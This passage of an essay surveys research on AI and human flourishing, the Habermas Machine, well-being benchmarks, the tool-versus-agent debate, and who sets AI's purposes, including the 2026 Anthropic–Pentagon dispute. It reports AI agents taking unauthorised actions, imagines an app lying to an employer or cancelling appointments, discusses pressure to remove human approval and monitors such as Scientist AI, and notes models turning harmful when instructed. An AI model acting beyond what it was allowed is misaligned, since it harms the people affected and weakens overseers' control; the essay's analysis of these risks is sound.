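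The loss of variety may depend on how people use the model. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), some participants worked with an AI that asked questions about their ideas instead of suggesting new ones. Their revised ideas were more varied than their original ones. If a chatbot asked the woman what her friend did the last time everything went wrong, she would probably write a toast that nobody else could give. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that in most earlier experiments the AI assisted a person who stayed in charge, so we can learn less from them about writing that AI does mostly by itself.

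When an AI makes texts more alike, individual writers have little reason to avoid it. A writer who gives it up may get lower ratings and adds only one unusual story to the total. The students who stayed on TikTok because their friends were there faced a similar problem, but they knew they were missing something, while a writer who sees only her own improved story may not know that it resembles everyone else's.

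Readers' ratings also don't measure the experience of doing creative work, which is where Illich thought people found joy. A trial that treated creativity as an end in itself would measure whether people still wanted to write a year later, as well as whether they had written something good.

### Agreement and peace

The best-known attempt to help people agree is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people should reason together in public. It works in four steps:

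1. Members of a group write down their opinions on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the system selects one that is likely to win broad support.
4. Members criticise the statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the AI's first statements gave majority and minority views roughly their fair share, and its revised statements gave minority views extra weight.

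A preference of 56% is a modest lead. Tessler and colleagues saw the main opportunity in mediation that is quick, fair and scalable, rather than better than any human's. Scale matters because there aren't enough trained mediators for every planning dispute.

Later work has examined whether people would accept such a mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not test the quality of the AI's work, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it suggests that a council could replace a human mediator with a better AI one and end up with a less representative group. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take people so much time. This would save time,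 but people would miss the chance to change their minds.

Some critics doubt that a discussion should aim at agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around consensus. If a system chooses the statement most people will endorse, it may choose one that avoids what they disagree about.

Suppose two towns share a river, and residents who spend an hour with an AI mediator all endorse the statement that both towns deserve secure access to water. Then, in a dry August, there is only enough water for one town's farms, and the upstream town closes the gate. The residents were sincere, but they hadn't agreed on who would get less water in a shortage, and nobody had the power to enforce the agreement. The farmers who most needed the water may not have taken part in the mediation.

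Peace between the towns would depend on things that discussion can help with but can't supply, such as reliable measurements of the river, a court that both towns obey, and some confidence that the other side will keep its word. Peace also doesn't always require agreement. In many cities, people with incompatible religions live side by side without settling which is right. The Habermas Machine's participants were British residents discussing public questions, and most were probably in no danger of fighting one another. The experiments are evidence about how to reduce disagreement, which may sometimes help prevent violence, but no one has shown that they prevented any.

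### Benchmarks for flourishing

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some organisations test models directly. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions based on current research into well-being: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. Language models judge the answers.

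They combine the seven scores by multiplying them and taking the seventh root:

overall score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

This is the geometric mean, which penalises imbalance. A model that scored 90 on six dimensions and 30 on the seventh would get about 77, compared with an ordinary average of about 81. A model with a zero on any dimension would get zero overall.

The choice of dimensions therefore matters a lot. A chatbot that handled questions of faith badly could not fully make up for it by handling friendship very well, even for a user with no interest in religion. Love and joy fit under relationships and happiness, but creativity and peace have no dimension of their own. Someone who thinks people should choose their own ends could reasonably object that the formula sets some of them in advance.

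HumaneBench is a benchmark from Building Humane Technology, which the technology news site Built In describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. It covers 800 situations, such as a teenager's worries about body image. Its criteria include attention, empowerment, honesty, safety and longer-term well-being, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. The 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% became harmful when told to ignore people's interests, according to the news site ForkLog. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model can write such instructions, though the benchmark doesn't show how often companies do.

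Neither benchmark measures what happens to a person who uses the model. One of HumaneBench's developers explains in *The measurement problem we can't ignore* that the benchmark tests single replies, and that finding out whether a chatbot fosters dependence over time requires other methods. In the student trial, for example, Sam's replies reduced loneliness no more than a journal did, though many of them would probably look excellent if judged one at a time.

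Using language models as judges creates a further problem if they favour the sort of answer that language models give. Goodhart's law would also apply if developers trained their models to score well with such a judge. Researchers could test whether a benchmark predicts anything about people by randomly assigning users to several models with different scores for a few months, much as Kirk and colleagues did with different values of λ. If people did better with the higher-scoring models, developers would have a reason to trust the scores.

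### Longer periods and larger groups

Developers often choose between chatbots by asking people which reply they prefer in a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage in that setting. Similarly, Sam improved students' moods on the day but didn't reduce their loneliness after two weeks. Therapy chatbots are an exception, since the Kai group's lower anxiety lasted for at least three months after the treatment period. A company therefore can't tell which early benefits will last without following people for longer. None of the companionship trials lasted more than four weeks, so they can't show the effects of using a chatbot for years.

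Effects on groups are harder to detect than effects on individuals. Doshi and Hauser compared the stories with one another, as well as asking whether each was good, and so found that they had become more alike. Most of the trials of companionship and well-being compared individuals, so they would miss a change that affected everyone.

If the woman gives up ChatGPT for two weeks but her friend doesn't, the woman may ring her friend with a question about a recipe, but her friend will still take her own questions to the chatbot, so half the calls they might have had never happen. If both gave it up, the effect on their loneliness might be larger than the one Zhao and colleagues found. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning whole halls of residence, instead of individual students, to go without AI for a term.

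## Whether AI is a tool or a superhuman agent

In the trials of companion chatbots, the AI talked and people decided for themselves whether to ring anyone. Newer software can contact people on a user's behalf. Suppose the company updates the lonely woman's app so that, when she asks it to arrange dinner with her friend, it checks her calendar, messages the friend, books a table and pays the deposit. She may think of the app as a tool, but the historian Yuval Harari would call it an agent. In an interview that Margaryan quotes, he said that AI is the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it could take power away from people.

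People object to calling AI a superhuman agent for different reasons. Some say that AI has no experience or intentions, so it can't be an agent. Some say that treating it as a creature leads people to make worse decisions, whatever it really is. Others accept that AI outperforms people at many tasks but deny that this makes it superhuman. Evidence about what AI systems do is relevant to each claim in a different way.

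### Experience and intention

Margaryan replies to Harari that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines currently can't do these things. She also rejects the idea that people and AI collaborate, citing critics who say that collaborators must be capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. In her view, the woman arranges the dinner, using the app as a tool.

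Vallor puts more weight on experience in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She writes that today's AI systems can't feel pain, joy, fear or love, and have no sense of their place in the world. If she is right, the app isn't being kind when it sends the friend a message, even if the message reads warmly.

Neither of them offers a test for whether a machine has experience, and philosophers disagree about what such a test would be. But a chatbot's own reports are poor evidence of experience, because a model trained on human writing would probably describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any.

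The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can be justified in talking about a machine's goals without settling any of this. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do:

- From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical state.
- From the design stance, she uses what its makers designed it to do.
- From the intentional stance, she asks what it believes and wants, and assumes that it will act sensibly.

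A chess program shows why the intentional stance is useful. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from its circuits, but a good player can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because that helps it win. Dennett thought that if attributing beliefs and goals to a system reliably predicts its behaviour, there is no further question about whether it really has them. Similarly, anyone who assumes that the app's goal is a dinner this week can predict that it will try another restaurant if the first is full, and suggest Thursday if the friend is busy on Tuesday.

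Dennett's standard is easy to meet, since even a thermostat counts as "wanting" the room at 20 degrees. He accepted this, but describing a thermostat in terms of goals adds little because its design is so simple. A harder problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed, is that nobody can infer a goal from behaviour without assuming something about how sensibly the system acts. Dennett builds into his stance the assumption that the system acts sensibly, which can turn out to be wrong. If the app abandoned the dinner task halfway through and started looking for flights, describing it in terms of goals would stop being useful.

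Dennett and Margaryan seem to use the word "agent" differently. The app selects actions in pursuit of a goal, so it is an agent in Dennett's functional sense, but it may have none of the inner life that Margaryan and Vallor have in mind. Dennett did not think his argument implied that machines are people. In 2023 he wanted governments to outlaw "counterfeit people", his term for AI that passes itself off as human.

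### The people behind the machine

In a *New Yorker* essay excerpted in Longreads' *There Is No A.I* (2023), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argues that the most pragmatic course is to think of AI as a tool. He describes the technology as "an innovative form of social collaboration." When someone asks a chatbot how to comfort a friend, for example, its answer draws on what thousands of people have written about comforting theirs. Lanier doesn't claim to have proved that AI isn't a creature. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he accepts that describing AI as a creature and describing it as collaboration are technically equivalent, but he prefers the second because he thinks it leads people to act better.

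Lanier's concern is partly about money. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), he pointed out that translation software needed new examples from millions of human translators every day because slang and current events keep changing. Companies presented the software as a freestanding mind and did not pay the translators. Lanier proposes crediting and paying people whose work contributes to an AI's output, an approach he calls data dignity.

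He also thinks the collaboration view gives engineers more options. People who see AI as a collaboration can change which data goes into it, whereas people who see it as a creature look for the right words to persuade it not to harm them, as in stories about genies. Lanier told Florence Read in an interview that when a chatbot behaves strangely, its makers should trace the behaviour to its human origins, such as a soap opera it was parodying. If the app wrote something cruel to the woman, looking for such a source would be more useful than wondering how she had upset it.

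Lanier compares the danger to the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max. He thinks the plane's flight-correction software was probably useful in itself, and that the disasters came from how Boeing sold it, withheld information about it and trained pilots. He sees a similar mistake when a company tells people that a chatbot is an intelligent companion they can trust or date. He has not changed his mind since. Boran (2026) reports in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* that Lanier recently compared a language model to Wikipedia, except that the model's contributors are far less visible and did not volunteer in the same way.

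Lanier grants that people could design and use AI so badly that it leads to human extinction, but he says they don't need to call it a creature to take that danger seriously.

His argument rests on consequences, so it can be challenged on the same grounds. Suppose the app sends 40 messages to the friend's office in an hour. Knowing that its phrases came from other people's emails won't help anyone prevent the next message. To do that, engineers need to know what the app was trying to do, what it has permission to do and how to stop it. Thinking of the app as an agent leads naturally to those questions, which someone who thinks only of collaboration may not ask in time.

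Lanier offers a partial answer in a thought experiment about small, cheap drones that kill people. He says it makes little difference whether teenagers or an AI direct them, because the drones do the harm and society has to control the drones. This advice also works for the app, which can't pay a deposit without access to a bank card. But the police can arrest teenagers, and the threat of prison may deter others. Neither works on software, which someone can also copy onto a thousand computers. Lanier added in 2014 that no AI was yet good enough to run such an attack, but AI has improved since then, so this is much less reassuring now.

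Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop a similar view, with more history, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, are ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. A price summarizes a great deal about what people want and what goods cost to make, and a language model summarizes a huge body of text, though both leave a lot out. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval."

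They set a demanding standard for intelligent agents, which must perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it and come up with new goals. They saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do all this one day, since human brains do. But they thought existing systems were very far from it, and that making large models larger would not turn them into agents.

Farrell and Shalizi updated the account in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they say more about who gains when a simplified description replaces the details. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed good grain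 with poor until the result just qualified for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. The woman is in a similar position if the app reduces her evenings to minutes watched and the company sells those minutes to advertisers.

This is a useful way to study AI, but it doesn't show that AI systems aren't agents. A tax office is a social technology, made of people, rules and files. It has no feelings, but a taxpayer can still usefully predict its letters by treating it as an agent that is trying to collect her money. Farrell and colleagues also wrote mainly about models, while the updated app combines a model with software that lets it act, check the results and try again. A model that only retrieves and rearranges text could still be part of a system that selects actions.

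### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also reject the view of AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can be important. Stephens, in a blog post of the same title about the essay, quotes their view that superintelligence is "incoherent as usually conceptualized."

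In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which presents their view as a worldview opposed to the one built around superintelligence. They were uneasy about people who had adopted their view after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, because one product update is very little evidence about where AI is going. By the same reasoning, one impressive product should not convert anyone to the opposing view, although a long run of them might.

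Critics have attacked both the name and the thesis. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reads Narayanan's comments as expecting gradual progress over a few decades towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do. If so, "normal" is a strange word to use. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from 2026, suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well explain its popularity, but it isn't a reason to think the thesis is false.

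Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that the app is an agent in Dennett's sense. They disagree with people who would plan for AI as if a rival species were arriving, and who would therefore choose different safeguards.

### Why useful tools tend to become agents

If agents are risky, companies could try to build only tools. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for neglecting this option. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he claimed that a tool should be the default picture of how artificial general intelligence would work. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes his distinction, which comes down to the second of two steps:

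1. Both kinds of system calculate which action would do best on some measure.
2. A tool displays the result for a person to consider, while an agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one. The driver can ignore that route, and the software has no reason to trick her into taking it. The woman's app would work like this if it suggested a restaurant and a message, then left her to book the table and press send.

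Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, argues that tools of this kind will lose out to agents. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a person has to approve every action, then:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (the person's share of the total time)

Suppose the app takes nine minutes to arrange a dinner and the woman takes one minute to approve it. Her share of the time is 1/10, so a faster model can make the whole process at most ten times faster. Near that limit, her approval takes up almost all the remaining time, and the company will be tempted to remove it. Gwern thinks firms can't afford many human checks in high-speed share trading, where a person's delay can cost a lot of money.

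People may also become bad at checking. In "advanced chess", human players chose among moves that chess programs suggested. Gwern writes that by about 2007 the humans were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, or how long to think about a problem, learns more from the same effort. Similarly, researchers who look at the results of a medical trial as they arrive can often stop much earlier than those who fixed the number of patients in advance. In what he calls a trivial proof, Gwern adds that an agent can always decide only to answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can do and more.

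The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it is better not to act. It also compares only the two systems' performance, and a company might sensibly accept worse performance in exchange for more control. The chess example is also limited, because both players agreed on what counted as winning and the human added only skill. The woman's approval adds information about the goal itself, because she is the one who knows whether she wants to see her friend this week. A minute's delay also makes almost no difference to her.

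Gwern expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents, but he is probably right about the commercial pressure to build them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, also argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them. It adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, even if its engineers wanted a docile tool.

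Karnofsky's distinction also weakens when people stop thinking about the advice. Gwern notes that Google Maps changes traffic across a city because so many drivers follow its directions. If the woman taps "approve" every time without reading, her app is nominally a tool but acts much like an agent.

### Long tasks and unauthorised actions

By 2026 companies had built many systems that carry out the second step themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours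 for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

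The two can differ a lot. Imagine two agents that each get 80 out of 100 bookings right. One always fails at the same 20 restaurants, so the woman can learn to phone those herself. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing at any restaurant. If she asks it to make five bookings, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so she would have to check every one.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. Together with the longer tasks, this is strong evidence that some AI systems are agents in the functional sense. They select a series of actions over hours, and people can't always predict those actions.

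AI agents can plan hours of work and correct their own mistakes, but this is not evidence that they experience anything. A sleepwalker can unlock the front door and walk down the street without consciously deciding to. Vallor's claim that AI systems feel nothing is therefore as plausible as before. Margaryan's position is harder to maintain in full, because these agents have at least a working equivalent of forethought and self-regulation. She could consistently answer that real forethought requires a mind, but she would then be giving up any claim about what the systems can do, which is what worried Harari.

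The evidence also doesn't show that the systems have ends of their own. An agent can take a step that nobody allowed while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. If the woman's app cancelled her dentist's appointment to free an evening for the dinner, it would have chosen the means itself, but its purpose would still have come from her, as a tool's does. Wiener had this worry about the learning machines of 1960, and it doesn't depend on their having ends of their own.

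Part of Lanier's argument still holds. Even when an agent does something that nobody authorised, people chose its training data, gave it access to other systems and decided how closely to watch it. Calling it a creature could distract from those choices. But it is no longer safe to say that describing AI as an agent always narrows people's choices, because they need to predict what such a system will do before they can decide what to let it do.

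The evidence is mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor, too. Unreliable agents fit their description of AI as an ordinary technology that takes years of engineering before people can depend on it. But agents can also work out a plan and then depart from their instructions, which electricity can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor could point to Knight Capital, a trading firm that Gwern mentions, whose automated system ran up large losses before anyone could stop it. Software took unwanted actions before language models existed, and people have learned to guard against some of them. It isn't yet clear whether the same safeguards will work on software that can look for a way around them.

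The 2026 evidence counts most against the claim by Farrell and colleagues that existing systems are very far from acting on a changing world and revising their plans. Their comparison with markets and bureaucracies can still hold without that claim. People have long lived with institutions that have no feelings and sometimes do things that nobody inside them intended.

### Better at tasks or more than human

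Vallor objects to calling AI "superhuman," however well it performs. At a conference in September 2023, she raised this objection with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who has warned that people may lose control of superhuman AI. On his website, he defined such a system as one that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks." Vallor asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster.

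By Vallor's account, Bengio interrupted her to ask whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. He then asked why a silicon machine could not perform all the computations that a brain performs. Later in the session he returned to her question and seemed to want common ground. Her essay gives only her side of the exchange, and Bengio might describe it differently.

His reply is a serious argument. If brains are physical systems that process information, and silicon can process information in the same ways, then nothing obvious prevents a machine from one day having empathy or moral intelligence. Vallor doubts that computation fully explains the brain, but she accepts that the idea is conceivable. She objects that his reply answers a different question, because she had asked about the systems that existed then. The possibility of an empathetic machine doesn't show that a fast machine is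 more than human.

Vallor thinks that "superhuman" means "human, but more so." Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, but more intensely. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people. Colossus, a British computer of the Second World War, broke codes faster than people could, and Vallor thinks a machine that beats people at many tasks is still the same kind of thing as one that beats them at a single task.

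She is only partly right about ordinary usage. Chess players have said for years that the best programs play at a superhuman level, and nobody takes them to mean that the programs are kind. Bengio's definition is clear enough if everyone remembers that it covers only tasks.

Vallor points out that OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work," a definition that leaves out playing with a child. Her main fear is that people who judge intelligence by such definitions will come to see themselves as slow and faulty machines.

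This could happen with friendship. The company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot replies within a second, never forgets a birthday and is available at three in the morning. The chatbot beats the woman's friend on each of those measures. Speed doesn't make up for the fact that the chatbot would never need the buyer's help, but a buyer who thought of friendship as a set of tasks might still conclude that it was a superhuman friend.

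The objection therefore holds however long the tasks that AI completes, but a machine that is superhuman only at tasks could still do enormous damage. Vallor recognises that the objection does not make these systems safe. She said nothing to Bengio's audience to suggest otherwise, and she agrees with him that governments urgently need to control powerful and unreliable systems.

### An AI designed not to act

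Bengio has since proposed a way to get much of the intelligence without the agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a system called Scientist AI that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part of it would develop theories to explain the data it receives, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system is meant to explain what it observes, whereas today's chatbots learn to imitate and please people.

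They also suggest using it to guard against other AI systems. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the action is to cause harm:

block the action if P(harm | action) > limit

The left side of the inequality is the probability of harm if the agent takes the action. Suppose the limit is 1% and the woman's app is about to tell her friend's employer that the friend is ill, so that the friend can leave work early for dinner. If Scientist AI estimated the chance of harm at 20%, it would block the message. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept.

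The proposal and much of what companies already do support the idea that agency is partly a design choice. The same language model can answer a question and stop, or run in a loop with access to email and a bank card. Before the update, the woman's app was more like Karnofsky's tool, and the company could reverse the update at any time.

Other parts of agency are harder to remove. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents. A system that has learned to predict what a scheming person would say has learned something about scheming, even if no one gives it a goal. Bengio and his colleagues hope to avoid this by having their system treat what people write as evidence to explain, not behaviour to copy. Their paper is a research plan, so it doesn't show that the method would work in a system as capable as the best agents.

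Even if it worked, Gwern's economic argument would still apply. A firm that used Scientist AI only to answer questions might lose customers to one that sold agents. Using it as a guard would suit a competitive market better, because the firm could still sell agents. But the guard would slow every action, and a company in a hurry could switch it off.

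## Who should set the purposes: users, developers, governments or the public

A guard such as Scientist AI can block a harmful action only after somebody has decided what counts as harm. For the lonely woman's app, the person or group deciding could be the woman, the company that runs the app, the company that trained its model, a government, or the public. All of them already have some influence over what AI does, and each has a reasonable claim to more.

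### Users

The argument for letting users set the purposes is autonomy. An app user's evenings belong to her, and she lives with the results. The objections to paternalism in design are also reasons to let her choose. She can change settings, write instructions such as "stop me at nine", or switch to another product, though switching gives her little power if all her friends are on the app.

Her choices can also affect other people. Suppose she asks the app to go through her friend's posts and photos every evening and report whom the friend has been seeing. Even if she still wants this after thinking it over, her friend would have good reason to object. Mill opposed interfering with adults for their own good but thought society could interfere to prevent harm to others. Under his principle, the woman has authority over her own bedtime but not over her friend's privacy.

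People disagree about where harm begins. Software that helps someone write a cold reply to a friend might hurt the friend, but few people would want it to refuse. Almost nobody, however, thinks it should help a user make a biological weapon. Someone other than the user has to decide which requests it should refuse, and at present the companies that train the models mostly do.

### Developers

AI companies know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and they can see patterns across millions of conversations that no single user would notice. They also made the product, so people will reasonably blame them if it does something terrible that they could have prevented.

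OpenAI and Anthropic each write a document describing how they want their models to behave, then train the models to follow it. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who may instruct the model | Anthropic, firms that build products on Claude ("operators") and users, who usually get trust in that order | OpenAI, firms that build products on its models ("developers") and users, with higher levels overriding lower ones |
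| How the model should settle conflicts | Mostly by judgement, guided by the reasons Anthropic gives | Mostly by the level of authority attached to each rule or instruction |
| What no firm or user may unlock | "Hard constraints", which rule out serious help with mass-casualty weapons, sexual material involving children, and helping a group to seize extreme and illegitimate power, among other things | "Root" rules, which include bans on helping to make weapons of mass destruction and on sexual material involving minors |

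Under either document, the company that runs the app ranks above the woman. The company could tell the model to discuss only films, and she could not override that. Anthropic lets operators restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against them. For example, an operator can't make Claude tell the woman it is human when she sincerely asks. Anthropic also tells Claude that it may refuse a seriously unethical request from Anthropic itself, but must not lie or sabotage anything to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down.

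No operator or user can remove the strictest rules, but each company can rewrite its own document. Because the documents are public, outsiders can notice and complain about changes, but they can't vote on them.

A document also can't show how a model behaves once people are using it. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Claude expresses in real conversations. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and removed the mainly factual ones, which left 308,210. A Claude model then labelled the considerations that seemed to guide each response. For instance, if a user complained that his job didn't match his role, Claude might suggest reshaping the role, which expresses "personal agency", or using the mismatch to build new skills, which expresses "professional growth".

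Huang and colleagues found 3,307 values. Helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness made up nearly 24% of all occurrences, while most of the others were rare and depended on the topic. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often when people asked for relationship advice. So if the woman asked why her friend never phones first, Claude might well talk about boundaries, even if she hadn't mentioned them. A different adviser might stress patience or loyalty, and the advice she gets could change how her next phone call goes.

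Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations and resisted them in about 5%. In another 7% it reframed them, acknowledging the user's concern but suggesting another way to look at it. Reframing was disproportionately common in conversations about mental health and relationships, where users may be least sure what they want.

These results describe Claude's behaviour and don't show that Claude holds anything to be worth pursuing, because Huang and colleagues count anything that appears to guide a response as a value. Claude models also did the labelling, and Huang and colleagues warn that they may be predisposed to find helpfulness, though human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. Anthropic has since replaced the models in the study. The study also can't show how much of the pattern came from Anthropic's rules, how much from the text Claude learned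 from, and how much from the users, who speak first. It does show that a chatbot's advice favours some values over others, whether or not anybody chose them deliberately.

In a survey that the polling firm YouGov ran for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, only 15% of 51,993 Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI. No institution in the survey scored lower. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government 19%, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little people trust the industry.

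Distrust of the companies is a serious objection to letting them decide for everyone, because people can't vote them out and they profit from the result, though it doesn't prove that they would decide badly. In the survey, 47% of respondents put legal liability for harm among their top three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, more than chose any other answer. If the companies' main claim to set the rules is their responsibility, it seems fair that somebody should be able to enforce that responsibility.

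### Governments

About 71% of people in the same survey wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only a fifth trusted the government to make the decisions. Both answers make sense if people want the government to act as a check on the companies.

A democratic government's best claim to set the purposes of tools is its lawful authority. Voters can remove it, courts can overrule it, and its laws bind firms that would prefer to ignore them. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, applies this argument to war in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that decisions about the conduct of war must remain with officials who are accountable to the President and the American people. Governments use this authority when they pass laws and also when they buy things, because a large customer can insist on its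 own terms. The main objection is that officials can misuse the same power, especially against people who refuse them.

Both arguments came up in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The rest of this account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude to fight with lethal autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told the department to include the term "any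 lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused two days later.

The government did much more than stop buying Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

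| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A section of the law on the armed forces, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |
| What the department may do | Stop using Claude, but not punish Anthropic | Remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

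In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim". She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her order left the military free to choose another supplier.

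The appeals court took the military's worry more seriously. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government had evidence of two incidents. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said of a possible operation that it would break the company's terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations. The two judges in the majority found this fear reasonable. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

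The dispute was still open on 20 November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

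The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on television that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the terms would interfere with much of the department's daily work, whereas terms covering only the two uses in the court's account would leave most of it unaffected.

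The Pentagon has a strong case for not depending on a supplier whose product may refuse an order during an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But these arguments support buying a different product, which both courts allow. They give much less support to cutting Anthropic off from customers who have nothing to do with the military, particularly when the company had stated its limits openly.

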